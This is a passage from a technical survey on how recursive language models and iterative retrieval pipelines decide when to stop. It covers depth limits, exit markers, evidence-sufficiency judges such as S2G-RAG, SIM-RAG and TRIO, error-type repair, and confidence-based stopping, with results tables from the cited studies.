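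When a run reaches the depth limit, the program replaces the recursive call with a single call to an ordinary model, without stopping or raising an error. Hugging Face's version does the same. The system prompt that Zhang and colleagues use for deeper runs reserves recursive calls for sub-tasks too difficult for a single model call. At the limit, therefore, sub-tasks that the model classified as too hard for one call get only one, and the run continues with whatever that call returns.

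A depth limit of 1 also does not limit the number of sub-calls. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from 2025, made hundreds to thousands of sub-calls on a simple task for which GPT-5 made about ten. Given a file of 3,182 short questions to classify, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made one sub-call per line. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt to group many lines into each call. Like any limit stated only in a prompt, this warning does not guarantee a maximum number of sub-calls.

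### Exit signals that fail

An RLM relies on self-assessed stopping. The root ends the run by writing `FINAL(...)` with its answer inside, or `FINAL_VAR(...)` with the name of a variable that holds the answer, and either signal can fail.

Some models send the final-answer marker too early. Zhang and colleagues saw models put a plan inside the marker, and the program then returned the plan as the answer. Other models confuse `FINAL` with `FINAL_VAR` and write a variable's name inside `FINAL`, which returns the name instead of the variable's contents. When Zhang and colleagues prepared runs by Qwen3-Coder as training data for a smaller model, they found that 16% of the turns they cleaned misused `FINAL` and 13% misused `FINAL_VAR`. They corrected these mistakes with a program before training, and the smaller model performed much better as a result.

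The signal can also fail to end a run that has finished its work. In one case, Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who met a condition. In its first step, it classified the data with sub-calls, identified 131 users and stored all 8,515 pairs in a variable. It tried to return them with `FINAL_VAR`, but the run did not end. It then checked the result several times and regenerated it five more times. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, the model ignored the stored pairs, which may well have been correct, and wrote a new answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12, some of it wasted on the repeated work.

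Sometimes the fault is in the program that reads the signal. In a replication discussed below, the open model Kimi K2 enclosed its reasoning in tags before writing the exit marker. The RLM library was not written to handle these tags and missed the answers, so every recursive run failed until the researcher added a function to remove the tags.

Implementations also differ in where they put the marker. Zhang and colleagues use the system prompt to instruct the model to write it in its reply and not in code, while Hugging Face's examples print it from code. A model that has learned one convention could fail to end a run under the other. Hugging Face also accepts a third signal, where the code sets a field named `ready` to true. This is probably safer, since the program can check a stored value without interpreting the model's prose.

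Training can also affect how a run ends. By default, Hugging Face's environment gives a final reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.1 for using up the iterations without answering. Like exact-match scoring, these rewards favour a guess over no answer.

### A replication at depth 2

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, March 2026) tested whether a second level of recursion helps. It compared three conditions on two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2: the plain model with the whole text in its prompt, an RLM at depth 1, and an RLM at depth 2. The plain model is sometimes labelled depth 0, but Zhang and colleagues use that term for a model that has the REPL and cannot make sub-calls.

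Wang used two tasks. In the needle search, the model must find one item hidden in a long, irrelevant text. In OOLONG, the model gets a list of questions and must work out, for example, which category of question is more common, so nearly every line matters. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 samples.

| | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, needle search (%) | 100 | 85 | 70 |
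| DeepSeek v3.2, needle search (seconds per question) | 3.6 | 89.3 | 344.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG (%) | 0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, needle search (%) | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG (%) | 86.6 | 60 | 55 |

The increase in time is the clearest result. DeepSeek took about 25 times as long at depth 1 as without recursion, and about 96 times as long at depth 2. Kimi K2 averaged as much as 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2.

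The evidence that a second level lowers accuracy is much weaker. DeepSeek's drop from 85% to 70% on the needle search is a difference of three questions out of 20. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 45% of the time. Kimi K2's score on that task did not drop, and its OOLONG score fell by the equivalent of one question. DeepSeek's gap between no recursion and depth 2 is six questions, which is harder to attribute to chance because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

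Wang inspected the outputs behind plain DeepSeek's score of 0 on OOLONG and found that the model had worked out the answers but had written long explanations when the scorer required a fixed format. The rise from 0 to 42.1% is therefore no evidence that recursion improved its reasoning. Kimi K2's plain run, which scored 86.6%, is a more useful baseline, and recursion lowered that score by more than 26 points. No text in the test exceeded 65,536 tokens, so both plain models could process each one whole, and the test left out the very long inputs for which Zhang and colleagues designed the method.

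The OOLONG percentages also include partial credit. Wang states the scoring rule for numerical answers as $\max(0, 1 - 0.75|y - \hat{y}|)$, which would give each whole-number answer 0, 0.25 or 1. An average over 20 questions would be a multiple of 1.25 points, which 42.1 is not. Both 42.1 and 86.6 fit the rule $0.75^{|y - \hat{y}|}$, under which an answer that is off by one earns 0.75.

In one OOLONG run at depth 2 in Wang's logs, DeepSeek took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens because it kept launching calls to verify answers it already had. A limit of a few minutes would have ended this run, but a token budget probably would not have. On the needle search, DeepSeek's average token use fell from 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, while the time nearly quadrupled.

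In another run, DeepSeek answered a needle-search question about "magic numbers" with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are magic numbers in nuclear physics. Wang takes this as a sign that deep recursion makes a model lose track of its text. The question's wording may have contributed, because it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", which looks like an unfilled template field.

### Later tests at depths 0 to 3

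In a revision from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared four depths on two models. One set of runs used GPT-5 as the root and the smaller GPT-5-mini for sub-calls, and the other used Qwen3-Coder as the root. CodeQA contains multiple-choice questions about large code repositories, BrowseComp-Plus contains multi-hop questions about 1,000 documents, and OOLONG-Pairs requires lists of pairs like the one described above.

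| Model and maximum depth | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
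| Qwen3-Coder, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

These results contradict the idea that a second level generally does harm. GPT-5 gained 18 points on OOLONG-Pairs between depths 1 and 3, while the average cost per question rose only from $0.33 to $0.39. That task has 20 questions, but the score rose at every step. On BrowseComp-Plus, the task closest to multi-hop retrieval, almost all of GPT-5's gain came from the REPL and the first level, and the second level added one correct answer out of 150.

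Qwen3-Coder's results vary much more by task. Between depths 1 and 2, it gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus and lost 22 on OOLONG, but its average over the four tasks changed by only about one point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to syntax errors. The model often writes faulty code, and each extra level requires more code, so errors spread into the sub-calls. This does not explain the gain on BrowseComp-Plus. The deeper runs also used a longer system prompt that described the recursive call, so depth was not the only difference.

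How the model divides the task can affect results even at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 on a set of long reasoning problems. An RLM raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6% but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. Hints about how to break up the problems raised the mathematics score to 32.0% at the same depth. A developer who sees poor results at depth 1 should therefore check how the model divides the task before raising the depth limit.

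### What unlimited depth can compute

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove what recursion can achieve in principle. In their model, a call operation pauses the current context and opens a new one for a sub-problem. A return operation closes the new context and passes only its answer back to the parent. Paused contexts stay in a stack outside the model's context window, so the stack can hold far more text than the window.

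Let $S$ be the longest context allowed, which must be at least as long as the input, and let $D$ be the number of contexts that can be open at once, including the root. An RLM at depth 1 corresponds roughly to $D = 2$. The results compare these systems with ordinary computers that have limited time or memory:

| Depth | Problems solvable with contexts of length about $S$ | If $S$ is polynomial in the input length |
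|---|---|---|
| $D = 1$, no calls | At least those that take time $S$, at most those that take time about $S^2$ | P |
| $D$ fixed | Those that need memory $S$ | PSPACE |
| $D$ unlimited | Those that take time $2^{O(S)}$ | EXPTIME |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those it can solve with polynomial memory, and EXPTIME those it can solve in exponential time. Each class includes the one before it, and most researchers believe that all three are different.

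The middle row follows from the size of the stack. With a fixed depth, the stack holds at most $D$ contexts, so total memory is at most $D \times S$, and a constant factor of $D$ does not move a system into a higher class. With unlimited depth, the stack can grow exponentially large while each context remains short.

Any limit that a developer sets in a configuration file is a fixed depth, so limits of 1, 3 and 100 all belong in the middle row. The theorems do not show that a limit of 2 is better than a limit of 1, so they are compatible with both Wang's results and those of Zhang and colleagues.

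The proof for unlimited depth also requires far more levels than any current system allows. It simulates a long computation by having each call compute the state at one step from the results of calls for earlier steps. For a computation of a million steps, each context needs only a short index, but the stack may become about a million levels deep. Unless the system saves earlier results, it may also repeat the same sub-calls many times. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

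Yang, Srebro and Li add that a recursive model still has to read the input. In a needle search, the difficulty is getting the relevant passage into the context, and deeper recursion helps only once it is there. This is consistent with Wang's needle search, where depth brought no benefit, although an RLM, unlike the model of Yang, Srebro and Li, can search the prompt with code.

### Recursion that ends by itself

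Yang, Srebro and Li also trained small models to make recursive calls. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles in which the model must decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Each call fixes one more variable. A branch ends when the conditions are all satisfied or contradict each other, so the depth is at most one more than the number of variables. The model reached 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which it had not seen in training. Guessing would give 50%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%, but it had no special training for the task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion.

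The second experiment is better controlled. It compares three versions of the same 3.18-million-parameter model, each trained to reproduce a solver's analysis of positions in 4×4 Go. One version wrote everything in a single sequence, one could erase and summarize its earlier work, and one used recursive calls. On positions like those in training, the single-sequence version reproduced 73.4% of the analyses, the summarizing version 71.0%, and the recursive version 91.8%. On positions that needed longer searches, the figures were 1.0%, 5.6% and 38.5%, respectively.

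In the logic puzzles, every call works on a smaller problem than its parent, so a correct run must end even without a depth limit. Retrieval questions have no such measure of size. A question derived from "Who built Lost Gravity?" can be as broad as the original, or can lead back to it. Algorithm 6 needs $K_{max}$ because nothing else in it guarantees that it will stop.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, argue that recursive models do better on longer problems because each call sees only the current sub-problem. This prevents them from learning shortcuts that fail when the problems change, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to match the final answer in training. A model that reads its entire working can learn such shortcuts, but they also found that it catches up on problems like those in training once it has enough data.

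The same isolation makes stopping harder, because a call that receives only its own sub-question cannot detect that an earlier call has already dealt with it. In the loop between A and B, the model that answers B is not told that A came first, so the surrounding program has to keep a record of past queries.

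## Judges that ask whether the evidence is enough

A judge can examine the retrieved text after each round and decide whether it is enough to answer the question, whereas round caps and depth limits end a run regardless of what the search has found. The simplest way to build such a judge is with a prompt. *TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge the question, the queries so far and the retrieved documents. The judge must decide whether these "provide sufficient information to answer the QUESTION correctly" and can reply only sufficient or insufficient.

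### What the plain prompt confuses

A model can output "sufficient" in response to such a prompt because the documents contain the facts the answer needs, because they are about the right subject, or because it can already produce an answer from its training and would output "sufficient" for almost any text. In the Lost Gravity example, the roller coaster's page is about the right subject but omits the country. A model may still label that page sufficient if its training lets it fill in the country where Mack Rides builds its rides, whether or not that country is correct.

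Corrective RAG (Yan, Gu and colleagues, *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2024) uses a judge that measures only whether the text is on topic. The judge is a small model, T5-large, trained to score the relevance of each retrieved document to the question. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system rates the retrieval "Correct" and answers from it.

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with freely available parts and ran it on 1,385 questions about little-known subjects. The system answered only two of the 40 questions about religion correctly, although the evaluator's most common rating for them was "Correct". A biography can match the name in a question perfectly without mentioning the person's religion. Yalavarthi also measured how much each word contributed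 to the relevance score in nine cases and found that the evaluator mostly matched names. Nine cases is a small sample, and the grading of answers relied on matching the wording of the reference answers, so it may have rejected some good answers about religion.

*Self-RAG* (2023) separates some of these questions. Its model writes four types of "reflection token": one calls for retrieval, and the other three rate relevance, support and completeness. The model can therefore rate a passage as relevant but the sentence based on it as poorly supported. However, the support token only rates text the model has already written against a passage, so it does not identify which fact a further search should look for.

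### A definition of sufficiency

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define sufficiency for a question $Q$ and a text $C$:

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{there is an } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C.$$

"Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to that question, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. A judge can apply this definition during a live run because it does not refer to the correct answer. For the same reason, a sufficient text can be wrong. If a page gives a false birthplace, a perfect judge of sufficiency will still end the search there.

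The text has to supply the connections between facts. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille settles it. Contradictory or inconclusive text counts as insufficient.

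Joren and colleagues took 115 pairs of questions and texts, labelled by hand whether each text was enough to answer its question, and tested whether models could reproduce the labels. They made the set difficult by including texts that were closely related to the question but insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of 2024, matched the labels on 87.0% of pairs with instructions alone and on 93.0% with one worked example added. The prompt told the model to list the smaller questions it would have to settle and answer each one before giving its verdict. Checking whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels on 80.9% of pairs, but a live system has no reference answer.

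### How models answer when evidence is missing

If models reliably refused to answer from insufficient evidence, a pipeline would not need a separate judge, because a refusal could trigger the next search. Joren and colleagues tested whether models do this on the same 115 pairs, of which 52 had insufficient text. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response.

| Model (2024) | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: refused | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: wrong |
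|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 | 12.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 | 25.4 |

When asked whether the text was sufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the human labels, yet it gave a wrong answer in 21 of the 52 cases where the text was insufficient. A model that can recognize missing evidence when asked may still answer without it. Retrieved text can also make a model less willing to refuse. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 100% of questions without retrieval and 18.6% with it. Part of that drop is desirable because the text did answer some of the questions, but Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of text in itself also raises a model's confidence.

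Models also often answer correctly from insufficient text on the standard test sets. On 500 MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o answered correctly in 61.4% of the cases that the Gemini judge had labelled insufficient, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 40.4%. Often the model had already learned the answer in training. Some questions have only two possible answers, such as yes or no, or one of two bands named in the question, so the model could guess correctly. In other cases, the text supplied one fact and the model had learned the other. In some of the remaining cases, the judge had mislabelled the text.

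A designer therefore has to choose whether the judge should stop the run when the text supports an answer or when the system would answer correctly, for whatever reason. The judges below differ mainly in which of these conditions their training labels represent.

### S2G-RAG: a judge that lists what is missing

*S2G-RAG*, published in July 2026, uses only the text to decide whether the evidence is enough. Its judge is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It receives the question and the evidence collected so far and returns two fields: `sufficient`, which is true or false, and `gap_items`, which lists the missing facts and must be empty when `sufficient` is true.

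Each gap has four parts. The category is a bridge entity, an attribute, a relation, an evidence span (a passage that confirms something) or "other". The target is the person or thing concerned, the slot is the missing property, and the description is a short phrase explaining the gap.

The loop calls the judge before the first search. If `sufficient` is false, the program takes the first gap in the list and appends its target and slot to the original question to form the next query. If either is missing, it uses the description, and if that is missing too, it searches with the question alone. The query does not include the gap's category. The search returns six documents, and another model selects the useful sentences by number, so it cannot reword them. The program copies those sentences into the evidence and calls the judge again. Once the judge returns true, or after four searches, a separate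 model writes the answer from the evidence.

The MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three rounds. A correct run in this format would look like this:

| Evidence when the judge runs | sufficient | First gap: category, target, slot | Words added to the question for the next search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | false | bridge entity, Billy Giles, place of death | Billy Giles place of death |
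| Giles died in Belfast | false | relation, Belfast, country | Belfast country |
| Belfast is in Northern Ireland | false | attribute, Northern Ireland, currency | Northern Ireland currency |
| Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling | true | none | no search |

Each row adds its fact to the ones above it. After the first search, any capable model could answer by recalling which currency people use in Belfast. The judge must still return false, because its training data was labelled under instructions to ignore outside knowledge, even when it would give the right answer. The rule adds two searches here, but it lets a user check every step of the answer against a retrieved sentence and prevents a false memory from ending the run.

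In a logged run from the paper, the question is whom Fredric Rieders testified against, given that this person killed as many as 60 patients and received three consecutive life terms to be served in Florence, Colorado. The first search found a passage naming Michael Swango as a serial killer who had killed as many as 60. Swango was the correct answer, but the evidence did not mention the life terms or the prison. The judge returned false with the gap "evidence span, Michael Swango, sentence length". The second search confirmed both details, and the judge returned true.

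### How S2G-RAG learned, and what its judge contributes

To make training data for the judge, *S2G-RAG* ran the pipeline with an untrained judge and recorded the question and the evidence at each round. Every run continued to the maximum number of rounds, so the records include the clutter that builds up after the useful facts have arrived. A teacher model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled each record with a verdict and a list of gaps. A filter removed records whose verdict clearly conflicted with a list of the pages needed for the question. The final set had 2,804 records, 1,396 labelled sufficient and 1,408 insufficient.

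The table shows scores on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B writing the answers. Every version uses BM25, a standard keyword search.

| Version | Exact match (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Whole documents instead of selected sentences | 39.5 | 52.5 |
| Judge without its training | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| No judge | 27.5 | 37.6 |
| SIM-RAG, for comparison | 32.7 | 43.3 |

Removing the judge lowers exact match by 15.8 points, but this removes both the decision to stop and the gaps that guide the next search, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Keeping the gap-based queries and running every question for the same number of rounds could separate them. The format of the gaps matters less, since queries made from a free-text description scored 41.5%. Even with an untrained judge, the system still scored 6.5 points higher than SIM-RAG, so most of the advantage comes from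 the design and a smaller part from training.

The paper also checks the judge against the list of needed pages, using GPT-4o-mini to select sentences and write answers. In 6.44% of the evaluated cases, the judge returned true although a needed page was missing. In 31.60%, it returned false although the search had found every needed page. Some of those decisions to continue may have been right, since the sentence selector can drop a needed sentence and the judge never receives the full page. Still, the judge errs more often by continuing than by stopping too early, and continuing is the less serious mistake.

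The whole process takes 1.61 seconds per question, compared with 0.38 seconds for a single search and answer. Replacing Llama-3-8B with GPT-4o-mini for answering and sentence selection raised exact match on HotpotQA to 51.0% without retraining the judge. This probably worked because the judge depends only on the question and the evidence, not on how good the answering model is.

### SIM-RAG: labels from practice runs

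SIM-RAG aims at the other target, a correct answer. Its paper, *Knowing You Don't Know* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has a retrieval system practise on questions with known answers. In each round, the system writes an answer and a rationale from the evidence it has. A program compares the answer with the reference and labels the state "Accept" if they match and "Reject" otherwise. The system then searches again regardless of the label. A set of $N$ questions with $T$ answering rounds each yields $N \times T$ labelled states and needs no human annotation beyond the reference answers.

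A separate model, called the critic, learns to predict these labels from the question, the evidence, the proposed answer and the rationale. The smaller critic is Flan-T5 with 783 million parameters. When trained to answer HotpotQA questions itself, this model scored only 14.7%, but as a critic it could judge the answers of much larger models. Judging is easier than answering because the critic only has to check whether an answer fits the evidence and the rationale.

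The labels record whether the answer was right, not whether the evidence was sufficient. If the model correctly guesses "yes" with no relevant evidence, the label is Accept. If the evidence is complete but the model misreads it, the label is Reject, and the critic learns to request an unnecessary search.

With GPT-4 writing the answers, the larger critic improved on the exact match of a single search, from 35.7% to 39.8% on HotpotQA and from 28.7% to 46.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA. On HotpotQA, the critic correctly rejected 63.9% and correctly accepted 13.6%. If these are shares of all cases, as seems likely, it was right 77.5% of the time. A critic that rejected everything would have been right whenever the answer was wrong, which was between 63.9% and 86.4% of the time, so these figures don't show whether the larger critic did better than that.

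Yang and colleagues also let GPT-4 judge its own answers in place of the smaller critic. GPT-4 did about as well as the critic on TriviaQA, whose questions usually need one document, but clearly worse on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They suspect that it accepted too many wrong answers. The test used an early GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of how well the leading models of 2026 judge their own work.

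A better critic could raise SIM-RAG's score. On 500 HotpotQA questions with up to six searches, SIM-RAG with the smaller critic scored about 30%, compared with about 20% for the model answering from memory. An oracle that accepted an answer as soon as it matched the reference reached 47.2%. No real judge could match that score, because the oracle also accepts lucky guesses.

Because the labels come from one system's successes and failures, the critic may need retraining whenever the answering model or the search engine changes. This may be why the SIM-RAG judge did badly when Luo attached it to Search-R1.

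### TRIO: labels from sixteen answers

TRIO, from November 2026, reduces the influence of luck by having its answering model answer each training question 16 times from the same evidence. It labels the state "sufficient" if all 16 answers are right and "insufficient" if none are. On a question with two possible answers, a model guessing at random would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 attempts. A model could still get all 16 right by making the same guess every time or by remembering the answer.

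The table compares the labels used to train the three judges.

| | S2G-RAG | SIM-RAG | TRIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | GPT-4o-mini's verdict on the evidence | One answer, checked against the reference | Sixteen answers, checked against the reference |
| Label if the model is right only from memory | Insufficient | Accept | Sufficient, if all 16 are right |
| Label if the evidence is complete but the model misreads it | Sufficient | Reject | Insufficient, if all 16 are wrong |

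Ren and colleagues discarded every state with a mixture of right and wrong answers. These were 5,312 of 49,785 states, or 10.7%. The judge therefore never sees a state in training from which the answering model is sometimes right. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, and its 16 answers are independent, the chance of discarding the state is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}.$$

At $p = 0.9$, 81% of such states are left out of the judge's training data, even though stopping there would usually be sensible. At $p = 0.5$, nearly all of them are left out. The judge therefore learns only from clear cases but still has to classify these states in a live run. They probably cluster around the round in which the decisive fact arrives, sometimes buried in other text, when deciding whether to stop is hardest.

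A developer could easily keep the mixed states by training the judge to predict the fraction of right answers, for example 11/16. The developer could then set the threshold according to how bad a wrong answer would be.

The remaining labels are also uneven, with 9,087 sufficient states and 35,386 insufficient ones. A judge that always replied "insufficient" would agree with about 80% of them. The evaluation measures the whole system's answers, so it does not show how often the trained judge is wrong or how it handles mixed states.

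It does test whether the judge is better than a counter. The table below covers MuSiQue and Bamboogle (a set of 125 multi-hop questions), neither of which was used to train TRIO.

| Stopping rule | MuSiQue, exact match (%) | Bamboogle, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 round | 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Always 2 rounds | 15.9 | 44.8 |
| Always 3 rounds | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Always 4 rounds | 15.5 | 45.6 |
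| Always 5 rounds | 15.3 | 45.6 |
| Judge without training | 15.9 | 44.8 |
| Trained judge, at most 3 rounds | 18.6 | 49.6 |

The untrained judge, an 8-billion-parameter model with the plain prompt, did no better than stopping after a fixed number of rounds. The trained judge gained almost three points on MuSiQue. Its lead on Bamboogle is five or six questions and could be due to chance.

Training the judge made less difference on the two sets that supplied the training questions. It raised exact match on HotpotQA from 42.8% to 43.5% and lowered it on 2WikiMultihopQA from 47.7% to 47.1%, although F1 there rose from 54.2 to 56.6. Ren and colleagues think the judge may have overfitted to its training data. The scores are evidence against this, because an overfitted judge should help most on the sets it was trained on, and this one helped more on the others.

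### Choosing the stage to return to

A judge that returns "insufficient" usually triggers another search, but the error may not be in retrieval. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) sorts failures by the earliest component whose error the run cannot recover from without intervention. The order matters because repairing a later stage does not help if an earlier one has failed. For example, rewriting the answer cannot supply a fact that the documents lack. The last column of the table below adds a sensible repair for each error.

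| Error | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The query was vague, or relied on a wrong name or assumption | Rewrite the query |
| Retriever | The query was reasonable, but the search missed the evidence | Search again with another method or source |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient, but the model drew a wrong conclusion | Generate the answer again |
| Format | The answer was right but did not match the reference wording | Reword the answer |

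During a live run, a judge has no reference answer, so it cannot identify these errors directly, but it can narrow them down by checking both the evidence and the answer. If the evidence is sufficient but does not support the answer, the model should generate the answer again. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers in 3% to 25% of cases with sufficient text. When SIM-RAG rejects an answer, it can only search again. S2G-RAG writes its answer after the loop has ended, so it cannot go back and regenerate it.

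Search errors and retriever errors are harder to tell apart, because in both cases a fact is missing. If several differently worded queries for the same gap return the same pages, the collection probably lacks the fact, and trying another source is better than rewording the query again.

Corrective RAG was an early attempt to choose a correction based on the quality of the retrieved documents. An evaluator scores each document. If at least one scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the documents and filters out their irrelevant parts. If all of them score below a lower threshold, it rates the retrieval "Incorrect", discards the documents, rewrites the question as keywords and searches the web. Otherwise, it rates the retrieval "Ambiguous" and combines both sources. Yan and colleagues added this middle rating after finding that a system with only two ratings depended too heavily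 on the evaluator's accuracy. The system makes at most one correction, then answers without checking whether the new text is sufficient.

In Yalavarthi's reproduction, the system answered 78.1% of questions correctly when the retrieval was rated "Correct", 19.3% when it was rated "Ambiguous" and 36.1% when it was rated "Incorrect". The ratings separated good retrievals from the rest but ranked the poor ones badly. Adding a Wikipedia search raised accuracy on the ambiguous questions to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.2%. Using the top document with no correction gave an overall accuracy of 51.4%.

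RAG-Critic (2025) makes finer distinctions. *S2G-RAG* describes it as using a critic, trained on a hierarchy of error types, whose feedback on what went wrong triggers a matching sequence of repairs. With the same answering model and search engine, RAG-Critic scored 40.0% on HotpotQA and 27.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, while S2G-RAG scored 42.0% and 39.0%. The two systems differ in too many ways for these scores to show that gap lists work better than error types.

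A failed S2G-RAG run shows why it can help to backtrack further than the last query. The task was to find a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. The first search found two villages, Cold Spring and Nelsonville. In the next three rounds, the gaps the judge identified concerned only Nelsonville and a club building there, and the searches never found the right page. Returning to the choice of village would have opened another line of search, but the system had no way to go back.

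### Declaring a question unanswerable

In the Philipstown run, the judge kept returning "insufficient" until the searches ran out. The answering model had to answer anyway, and it named the wrong district. The system had no way to warn the user that the judge had found the evidence insufficient.

*Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* describes a judge that can declare failure. The system turns each retrieved document into a short record with a label (supportive, contextual or irrelevant), a summary, any useful extract and a confidence score. It keeps the irrelevant records so that later queries can avoid repeating searches that found nothing useful. With GPT-4.1-mini, leaving out the irrelevant records lowered exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 50.8% to 47.1%.

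After each round, the judge checks whether all the records together are sufficient. If they are, the system answers immediately. If not, the judge can report three kinds of problem: missing information, conflicts between supportive records, and directions that have proved useless. The system takes these into account in its next query.

The judge makes a final assessment at the maximum number of rounds, which is five in the main experiment. It declares the question unanswerable if key parts still lack support, the newest documents are mostly unhelpful, and the useless directions have stopped changing from round to round. The judge may declare failure only at this limit, even if these signs appear much earlier.

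The evaluation reports only answer scores, which count a refusal as a wrong answer, so it does not show how often the judge refused or how often it was right to refuse. Measuring this requires questions with and without answers, such as MuSiQue's paired versions, and two error rates, one for refusals of answerable questions and one for answers to unanswerable ones. Both rates are needed because a judge can easily improve either one alone by refusing more or less often. Refusing too often can reduce the number of correct answers. With no searches allowed, SIM-RAG gave fewer correct answers than the same model without a critic, because the critic withheld some that were right.

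Training the answering model to refuse has not worked well either. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on MuSiQue questions. In a fifth of the examples, all with insufficient text, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". After this training, the model's refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

Refusing whenever the evidence is insufficient would also discard many good answers. GPT-4o, for example, correctly answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions for which it lacked enough text. Joren and colleagues had more success with a small statistical model that combined the sufficiency label with the answering model's own confidence that it was right, and refused when the combined score fell below a threshold. On HotpotQA, when the system answered about 70% of the questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers were over five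 percentage points more accurate with this method than with confidence alone. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the statistical model gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the label made no difference.

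## Stopping when the answer settles or the model is confident

The judges in the previous section examine the evidence. Another kind of judge needs less computation because it examines only the answer, and it ends the loop when the answer looks settled. It can use a confidence score that the model outputs, the probabilities that the model assigned to its answer tokens (especially the gap between the top two candidates), or whether the answer repeats from one round to the next, but a wrong answer can score highly on all three.

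### Stated confidence

Any model can state its confidence, even if its developer hides the token probabilities, but the stated confidence is usually high. In *TASR*, from June 2026, three open models of 24 to 31 billion parameters answered questions over several rounds and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in each round. The rating was 5 in 96.5% of rounds, so a threshold could barely distinguish between them.

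The order of the prompt explains some of this. When the model had to give its rating before its answer, the share of 5s fell to 62.7%, and a rule using calibrated ratings then worked better than one using answer stability. But the answers got worse, with F1 after five rounds falling from 69.4 to 63.8.

The leading models of 2026 differ in how far their confidence ratings can be trusted. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on 41 questions, three times each, using a searchable collection of synthetic financial documents. When the collection included irrelevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for 118 of its 123 answers. Those ratings averaged 98.4, and 81.4% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave ratings of 90 or more for 81 answers. Its ratings for those answers averaged 93.5, and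 88.9% of them were right.

If a loop had stopped whenever the rating reached 90, it would have accepted 22 of GPT-5.6-sol's 26 wrong answers. With Fable 5, it would have accepted only 9 of the 23 wrong answers that came with a rating, but would also have sent 23 right answers back for more searching. These figures probably overstate the problem, because Sánchez found that the grader marked some right answers wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had ratings of 80 or more, and a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

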